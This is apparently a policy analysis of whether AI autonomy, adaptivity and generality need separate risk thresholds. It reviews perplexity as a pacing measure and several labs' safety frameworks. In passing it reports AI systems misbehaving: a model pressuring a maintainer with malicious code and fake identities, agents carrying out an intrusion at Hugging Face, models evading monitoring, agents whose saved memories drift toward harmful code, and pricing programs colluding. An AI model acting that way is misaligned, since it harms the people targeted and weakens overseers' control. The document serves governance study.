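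The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test gives some support to this argument, because Claude Mythos 5 combined malicious code with invented identities to pressure a maintainer. Hendrycks and colleagues' definitions of dangerous AI also involve more than one skill. Their "Pandemic AI" must be able to both design and produce a new pathogen, and their "Cyberwarfare AI" must carry out a multi-stage attack. But they note that such systems could arrive before AGI, since the danger comes from combining a few particular skills, which requires much less than human-level breadth.

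Those skills also don't have to be in the same model. A person could use one program to design a molecule and another to order the ingredients, or a general agent could operate both. Limiting each model's generality would then do little, because the combination would still be broad, though it would make the project harder for someone who didn't know which tools to combine.

Breadth also makes a system's uses harder to foresee. Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that safety guarantees take longer to build for a system that is good at many things. If a system has ten skills, evaluators can check all 45 pairs for dangerous combinations. With 100 skills there are 4,950 pairs, and many more combinations of three or four. No developer could test them all, so some harmful uses will probably be discovered only after release.

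However, Burden and Hernández-Orallo also argue that generality can make a system more predictable at a given level of difficulty. An assistant that can do every easy task will surprise its users less than one with hidden gaps. The failures in *Humanity's First Exam* mostly come from such gaps, and a similar gap contributed to the Uber crash. Making a system's competence more even is likely to reduce accidents, even if adding new skills gives malicious users more capabilities to misuse.

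Most scenarios of severe harm depend on skill in one domain, which is the strongest reason to doubt that breadth is a major risk of its own. If a dangerous model lost its knowledge of poetry, cooking and medieval history, it would be much narrower but no less useful to a bioterrorist. If it lost its knowledge of virology instead, it would be much safer but barely narrower. Biological design models can also be hazardous with almost no breadth.

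Burden and Hernández-Orallo observe that, with capability held fixed, a more general system does worse on difficult tasks, which may be the more dangerous ones. The all-rounder and the specialist, for example, have equal capability, but only the specialist can do tasks at the two highest levels of difficulty. In practice, though, capability doesn't stay fixed. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten parts of the AGI score and lower on none, so a newer model may be both broader and more skilled.

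Limiting breadth would put its benefits at risk. A small hospital with no security staff could ask one assistant to check its network, install updates and explain a new procedure to nurses. The hospital benefits from having all these skills in one assistant, whereas an attacker may need only a few of them. A cap on generality would therefore restrict many harmless uses to hinder a few harmful ones.

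On this evidence, breadth mostly makes other dangers worse, by helping less expert people use a dangerous skill and by adding uses that nobody has tested. This is a stronger argument for testing broad systems more widely than for restricting them because they are broad. For example, if a model is close to a threshold for biological skill, evaluators could also check whether it can plan a long project, obtain supplies and guide a beginner through laboratory work. They would learn more about the risk from those results than from the model's score across all human abilities.

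## Do the three properties rise and fall independently?

If generality mostly makes other dangers worse, a regulator might wonder whether to score it separately. Measuring autonomy, adaptivity and generality takes three sets of tests. If the three always rose and fell together, one set would be enough, because any system over the limit on one property would also be over it on the others.

The properties would have to move together very closely, though, for a threshold on one to stand in for a threshold on another. Suppose two properties each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, which most researchers would call strong. A rule covering the top 10% of systems on one property would miss about 44% of the top 10% on the other. Even at a correlation of 0.95, it would miss about 22%.

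Whether the three properties rise and fall independently is a different question from whether each can do harm on its own, though people often confuse the two. Heavy drinkers are more likely than other people to smoke, but alcohol damages the livers of drinkers who don't smoke too. A campaign against heavy drinking aimed only at smokers would reach many heavy drinkers but miss the rest. Similarly, autonomy and generality could be closely correlated across AI systems, and a narrow trading program could still lose a fortune through autonomy alone.

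### What benchmark scores have in common

Researchers often study correlations between tests with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that would explain the pattern of scores. For language models, it usually finds one large factor, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others.

But one factor can account for most of the variance in test scores even when one property is independent of the others. If every pair among ten tests of coding and reasoning had a correlation of 0.8, a single factor would account for 82% of the variance. If an eleventh test, of learning after release, had no correlation with the other ten, the same factor would still account for 75% of the variance across all eleven. An analyst could fairly call that factor dominant, but it would not help predict the eleventh score.

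Epoch AI goes a step further and builds a single factor into its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The index predicts a model's result on a benchmark as

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply results improve as capability rises. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. However, a model that is excellent at code and poor with pictures gets only one value of *C*, somewhere in the middle. The index assumes that capability has one dimension, so its popularity isn't evidence for that assumption.

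The ECI and METR's time horizons have risen roughly together. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program or person rewards good results. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that broad skill and autonomous capability improve together, because any two quantities that rise year after year will look correlated.

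A more informative test is whether the measures diverge when the work changes. Some forecasters convert ECI scores into METR horizons and extrapolate from them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such estimates with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real work and finds that the gap has been widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The widening gap means that the two measures are growing at different rates, whereas a constant gap could mean that the conversion was wrong by a fixed factor.

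Training methods may explain part of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The same METR update that found horizons of about a working week also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can therefore reach long horizons on checkable tasks before they become equally skilled at everything else.

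We can't learn much about adaptivity from these data. The benchmarks behind the ECI test language models with fixed weights, mostly on tasks that don't build on each other, so adaptivity varies too little to show whether it correlates with autonomy or generality. The sample also leaves out programs that act on their own but do only one thing, such as Knight Capital's order router, the pricing programs and AlphaGo. Adding a few thousand of these would weaken the link between autonomy and generality.

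The little available evidence suggests that learning ability is partly separate from starting skill. When Philip and colleagues tested two models at Meta, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol without memory, but lower when both could draw on experience sorted by topic. The test covered only two models, and the result may depend on the memory software as much as on the models.

Breadth could come at the expense of skill. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that the more a system specialises, the less computing power it may have left for other kinds of task. They expect generality and capability to affect each other without being tightly linked.

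### How the properties help one another

Uncorrelated properties can still be more dangerous in combination. A lorry's weight is a poor predictor of its speed, but the energy in a crash depends on both.

Breadth helps an agent work longer without supervision, because long jobs run into obstacles nobody planned for. A programming agent may find that a password has expired, that the instructions are in German, or that it has to email someone for a missing file. If it can deal with 80% of such obstacles, it will get past four on average before it needs help, and it has an 11% chance of getting past ten in a row. If it can deal with 95%, it will get past 19 on average, and its chance of getting past ten in a row rises to 60%. A fairly small gain in breadth therefore lets the agent work alone for much longer.

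Memory also lets an agent work unsupervised for longer. An agent that saves its progress can stop and resume, instead of having to finish before its context fills up or start again. OpenAI's agents did this as a group, through shared notes, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Long unsupervised work, in turn, gives a system experience to learn from. The pricing programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high. A manager approving one price a minute, day and night, would need almost seven months to approve 300,000. If approval had been required, the programs could still have learned, but so slowly that the seller would probably have given up.

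Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe a similar loop. As a system gains control over its surroundings, it gets new affordances, which let it do new kinds of tasks. A broader and more capable system may then find weaknesses in its surroundings and gain still more control.

The links between these properties can also reduce harm. An agent that remembers a warning about a fragile database is less likely to damage it the following week, and an agent with broader skills may recognise a legal problem that a specialist would miss. Evidence that the properties interact therefore does not by itself show that every combination increases harm.

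### Adding or multiplying the risks

Suppose evaluators score autonomy (*A*), adaptivity (*D*) and generality (*G*) from 0 to 1. The simplest additive model of risk averages the scores, so that each property contributes the same amount whatever the others are:

*R* = (*A* + *D* + *G*) / 3

A multiplicative model makes each property's effect depend on the other two:

*R* = *A* × *D* × *G*

The models give very different answers when one property is near zero. The scores in this table are invented.

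| System | *A* | *D* | *G* | Additive risk | Multiplicative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program with fixed rules | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Office assistant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Coding agent with memory | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Coding agent with most of its notes deleted | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The multiplicative model can't be right as it stands, because it rates the trading program as harmless, yet Knight lost more than $460 million using such a program. The additive model implausibly implies that giving an agent a memory adds the same risk whether a person checks every action or nobody checks for a week.

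The choice of model matters for safeguards. In the bottom two rows, deleting most of the coding agent's notes cuts its risk by only 20% in the additive model but by 90% in the multiplicative one. The Hugging Face incident suggests an effect somewhere in between, because without the shared notes the intrusion would probably have been slower and smaller but might still have happened.

A more realistic formula would include both kinds of effect, for example

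*R* = 0.1(*A* + *D* + *G*) + 0.7(*A* × *D* × *G*)

This gives the trading program a risk of 0.10 and the coding agent 0.51, and deleting the notes lowers the agent's risk by 58%. The weights are arbitrary, though, and they can't be estimated from incidents, which are too few and too varied. All these formulas would also give a risk of zero to a biological design model that scored zero on all three properties, so any of them would need a separate term for domain capability.

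Experiments could provide better weights. Researchers could build eight versions of one agent, covering every combination of high and low scores on the three properties, and give them all the same tasks. If the additive model is right, memory will cause the same number of extra failures in supervised and unsupervised agents. If the properties' effects multiply, it will cause many more in the unsupervised ones. Das and colleagues' paired agents differed only in whether they could learn, so their results can't show which model is right.

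Burden and Hernández-Orallo use a grid in which some squares can be pits that an agent can't leave, and they define risk as the agent's chance of falling into one. The grid is an easy place to start because researchers can change a single property of the agent and see how the risk changes, though the results might not carry over to office software.

### Perplexity as a single measure

The leading proposal for a single measure sets aside the three properties and uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, the task language models learn from. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), had made the case for it eight days earlier.

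Before a model learns to be an assistant, developers train it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. To calculate perplexity, they give the model *N* tokens of text it hasn't seen and record the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*N) / *N*)

If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, its perplexity would be 4. Its average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

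Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this simple process, and that the other methods mostly harness it. The measure has also remained useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity should also reflect improvements that a compute limit would miss, because a better algorithm can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation.

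The strongest statistical support for using perplexity to track general capability comes from Ivanov (2026), *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which covers 19 open-weight reasoning models. A linear regression using only release date and the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model explained 90% of the variance in ECI scores.

But models released later still scored higher at the same perplexity. Their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If that ratio held for all developers, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks it might not hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap left developers with no other way to improve them.

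Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their general capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to Kaplan's reply, as reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which is more capable.

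Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z would assign a probability of zero to any token containing one, which would make its perplexity infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would easily spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once.

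Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Reinforcement learning is a large part of how models learn to carry out long tasks, so a cap on perplexity could leave generality roughly where it was while autonomous capability kept rising. That would weaken the correlation that justified using one measure.

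Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but still favour a limit. They argue that missing some kinds of progress makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, and that companies could amend it as problems appeared. They worry most that labs would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly if someone lifted or broke the limit.

Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the two companies' views are closer than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

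### What perplexity can show about each property

Perplexity is most informative about generality, because predicting varied text takes knowledge of many subjects. However, the result depends on the text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own code. That might favour recent models, which train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results ease this concern, because perplexities on web pages, code and a mixture of other text were strongly correlated.

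Perplexity is an average, so it can still hide a gap in a model's knowledge. Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of the test text, and a developer removes enough of it from the training data to double the model's loss on those passages from 2 to 4. The model's overall loss would rise by only 0.002. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so that rise would undo about a month of progress. Removing the virology could make the model far less useful to a bioterrorist, but a regulator looking only at perplexity would hardly notice.

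A model with lower perplexity doesn't necessarily make more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can be right more often and still score worse if it is too confident when it is wrong. Suppose one model's top choice is correct for nine tokens out of ten, with a probability of 0.6 each time, but it gives the correct tenth token a probability of only 0.001. Its perplexity is about 3.2. Another model's top choice is correct for only seven tokens, again with a probability of 0.6, but it gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 in the other three cases. Its perplexity is about 2.1, which is better despite the extra mistakes.

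Perplexity has tracked autonomy poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Time horizons were doubling about every seven months, so they grew more than 20-fold over that period. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. But the correction would have to be enormous to make perplexity a good guide to autonomous capability in those years.

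In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since February, at 0.156 a year. The ECI and METR's own capability index show no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models benefit from producing more tokens as they work on an answer. Perplexity also can't measure permitted autonomy, since a model's loss is the same whether its users approve every action or none.

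Perplexity is least useful for adaptivity, because developers normally measure it before release, on a pretrained model with fixed weights. Models with lower perplexity tend to be better at learning a task from examples in their context, but perplexity doesn't measure what a system will later save in memory or how its weights will change. Two assistants built on the same model would have the same pre-release perplexity even if one forgot every conversation and the other spent six months learning from its users.

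## How do AI companies' safety frameworks treat the three?

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with a separate threshold for autonomy and later dropped it. Neither appears to have had one for adaptivity or generality. A regulator who wanted a separate autonomy threshold would face many of the difficulties that led the companies to drop theirs.

### OpenAI divides up "model autonomy"

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each had its own scale from low to critical, so a model could in principle reach the top of the autonomy scale regardless of its other scores.

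The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, stayed a tracked category, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire resources well enough to cause severe harm. Learning isn't part of that definition, although the category's name includes "adaptation".

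OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
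- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

These criteria exclude most of the harm that autonomy has caused so far. Knight Capital's 2012 software cost the firm $460 million, which is well under 1% of the damage the criteria require.

OpenAI said it moved the two abilities because their threat models, the accounts of how they would lead to harm, were not "sufficiently mature". It did not say which criteria they failed. Difficulty of measurement seems unlikely to have been the main problem for long-range autonomy, since METR had published its time horizon a few weeks earlier. OpenAI more likely saw autonomy as something that makes other dangers worse, since it uses research categories partly for abilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks.

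In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that RepliBench, published around the same time, had shown models coming close to self-replication. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to track both abilities at the top level, and argued that a company can't protect itself if it defends only against attacks it can describe in detail. This is a fair criticism of the "plausible" criterion, which favours familiar dangers. But it is hard to decide where to set a threshold without a threat model, as Anthropic had already found.

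OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes harm that relies on a tracked capability. A model that spread by hacking into a cloud company would count under cybersecurity, while one that rented servers with money it had earned might count under replication. Since advanced hacking is one of the more likely ways a model could escape, the replication category covers fairly little.

OpenAI has no threshold for autonomy, but autonomy still affects which safeguards it requires. If a model reaches the High or Critical level in any tracked category, the company must report on its safeguards against the model causing harm without a malicious user. It can argue that the model isn't capable of carrying out the harmful task autonomously, or that the system's design and restricted permissions prevent it. The first argument concerns autonomous capability, and the second concerns affordances and permitted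 autonomy.

### Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation that automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a checkpoint that would prompt further testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it came to believe that replication at the level it had chosen didn't justify the stricter safeguards.

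Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a checkpoint for models that could autonomously do "a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks" that would take an expert two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to meet or nearly meet a security standard designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its models. It would also publish an update and start testing whether the model could automate AI research.

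Because the checkpoint was a number, outsiders could compare it with METR's results. But its definition gave no success rate, and the choice of rate can change a time horizon enormously. The range was also narrow compared with the pace of progress. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or about 14 months at the pace METR found for 2019 to 2025 and about seven months at the pace it found in 2026. At a 50% success rate, METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was within the range, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was beyond it.

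A model would reach the next threshold up if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all its more capable models, so that its safeguards wouldn't depend entirely on that judgement.

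Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no autonomy checkpoint. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the newest entry on the policy page in mid-November was an August risk report, which suggests that 3.4 was still in force.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite, neither of them specific to autonomy. It found that listing safeguards for future capability levels in advance was too rigid. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole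 industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

### Combining autonomy with access and deception

Anthropic now treats autonomy as one part of a threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

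Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on its capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, and also on how much people rely on it and what it can access, which vary by deployment. The same model could therefore be over the threshold inside Anthropic, where it might influence how the company trains later models, and under it in a school. Taking deployment into account avoids burdening harmless uses.

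The drawback of a verbal standard is that it is vague. Anthropic doesn't say how much autonomy is "moderate", and it says it can't yet specify which evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A limit in hours would go out of date, but people outside the company could at least check it. With a verbal standard, the company that wants to use the model makes most of the judgement itself.

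Anthropic's disclosure rules come closer to a threshold for permitted autonomy. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The reports must cover any internal model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This requirement depends on how much unsupervised work Anthropic gives the model. When it applies, the company must analyse and report the risk, but doesn't have to reduce the model's autonomy.

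OpenAI has also combined autonomy with deception. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet a California law and the EU Code of Practice, adds "loss of control" to the risks that the company assesses. The framework bases its levels on a model's autonomy, ability to deceive and potential to take unauthorised action.

| Tier | Work the model can do | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow situations when strongly prompted |
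| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation and monitoring |
| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

The tiers are based on the assumption that the two abilities improve together. No tier would fit a model well if it could work alone for weeks but was bad at deception, or if it was good at deception but needed constant help with its work. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

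### Automated research

Both companies have kept firm thresholds for one use of autonomy, automating AI research. Both worry that research could speed up so much that other dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone is ready for them.

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress fivefold for several months. At that pace, an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks.

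Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 9×. Two such years would give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means improving 81× in a year rather than 18×. Anthropic compares the current rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.

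Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. It clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken "doubling" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

METR's findings suggest that the call was close by then. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold improvement instead of the 81-fold one at a factor of 2, a difference too small to measure with confidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible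 that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

On 9 November, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, the company declared in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The filing is therefore compatible with the report, which was about a single model.

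Allowing forecasts makes sense for a danger that grows quickly. By the time test results show that research has sped up, the research behind them is already finished, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has missed such an acceleration before. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, and that the company's redactions prevented METR from describing some of the forecasts.

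The consequences of crossing the threshold are fairly mild. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and pursue ambitious security projects, which it had already launched by April. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

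This threshold does not really measure autonomy, because a company could double its rate of progress with assistants that never act without approval, while a model that could run a freight business alone for a month might contribute nothing to research.

### Autonomy inside the cyber thresholds

A company can also make autonomy part of a threshold for a dangerous skill. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target "given only a high level desired goal". A model that needed an expert to correct it at every step would not qualify.

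By contrast, a model reaches the Critical level for biology if it can either make a biological threat without human intervention, using connected laboratory equipment, or enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model with almost no autonomy can therefore reach this level. This seems sensible, because in biology a model that only gives advice may be as dangerous as one that acts on its own.

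OpenAI linked autonomy to cyberattacks in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), explaining that models able to work alone for longer could enable brute-force attacks, in which the attacker keeps trying. Its models' score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Those scores came from different models, so greater skill could also explain the increase.

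On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor had broken through the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, which is direct evidence on the autonomy part of the threshold.

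The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued. It then judged its safeguards good enough to release the model. Both the threshold and the Hugging Face intrusion in July contributed to the pause.

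Some of the new safeguards limit how much autonomy Astra is allowed. An automated monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before Astra continues. OpenAI warns that the monitor may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

OpenAI's internal rules now depend on affordances as well as capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors all use with tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This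 resembles a limit on the time between checks, with software doing the first check. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

None of these internal rules came from a threshold for autonomy. In the same statement, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and promised to revise the framework to better reflect "the environments in which [its future models] operate". That revision might add permitted autonomy and affordances to the framework.

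### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google DeepMind made much the same change as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a critical level for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. Version 2, in February 2025, dropped this level and introduced levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, to undermine human control. Version 3, in September 2025, kept that approach and had a separate level for fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI models.

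Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the capabilities that could cause them. It covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Autonomy is part of some of the outcomes it lists, such as an automated, end-to-end break-in to a well-protected corporate network. OpenAI says its five criteria draw partly on Meta's framework, which may help explain why neither company treats autonomy as a separate category.

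The August 2025 version of xAI's Risk Management Framework covers malicious use and loss of control. Its main test for loss of control is how often a model lies under pressure on a benchmark called MASK. The limit is 50%, which is not very demanding. This threshold applies to a model's inclinations, so a model that could work alone for a month would still pass if its rate of lying stayed within the limit.

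The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. It analyses each danger by where the model is deployed, the source of the threat and the capability involved. The laboratory tests models for self-replication, among other dangers, and in 2026 it began testing whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. It has come closest of these developers to treating adaptivity as a danger, but it places these tests under uncontrolled automated AI research rather than giving adaptivity a separate line.

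### Learning after release and breadth

None of these frameworks seems to have a threshold for how much a system learns after release. The nearest equivalent is a rule on when to test a model again.

In version 2.2, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or when six months of retraining and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic doubled the interval from three months because frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It used calendar time because it had no way to measure the effect of the improvements directly. The current policy replaces this rule with the regular Risk Reports. The simulated customer-service agent that learned to give refunds went wrong after fewer than 60 conversations, and a help desk that handles 60 an hour around the clock would have about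 130,000 in three months.

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 version requires them after a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as allowing customers to retrain it or adding a major feature. Adding long-term memory to a chatbot could well count as such a change. But the tests would then be due when OpenAI switched the memory on, not later, when the memory had changed the chatbot's behaviour.

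Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. With this exception, OpenAI could miss the kind of drift that Shao and colleagues found in SE-Agent. The agent's saved memories made it more willing to write harmful code, which isn't necessarily a change in capability. OpenAI would have to reassess the model if it had reason to think its earlier conclusion was no longer sound, but someone would first have to notice the drift.

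The companies don't say why they leave out learning. The most likely reason is that their main models have fixed weights, so most changes in behaviour come from updates that the developer makes and can test. That reason weakens as more agents rely on stored memory.

Breadth gets even less attention. Tier 3 of OpenAI's loss-of-control scale includes beating experts at "diverse, open-ended, complex projects", a demanding standard of generality, but this is only one part of the tier. Anthropic's old checkpoint required a "wide range" of tasks, all in software. Breadth would also fit OpenAI's criteria poorly, because it has no single path to severe harm and people disagree about how to measure it. On the evidence so far, leaving out breadth seems easier to defend than leaving out learning.

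The table covers the versions discussed above. A re-testing trigger is a change or a length of time after which the company assesses a model again. None of these triggers depends on how much the system has learned from its users.

| Framework | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | Own threshold | Re-testing trigger | Absent |
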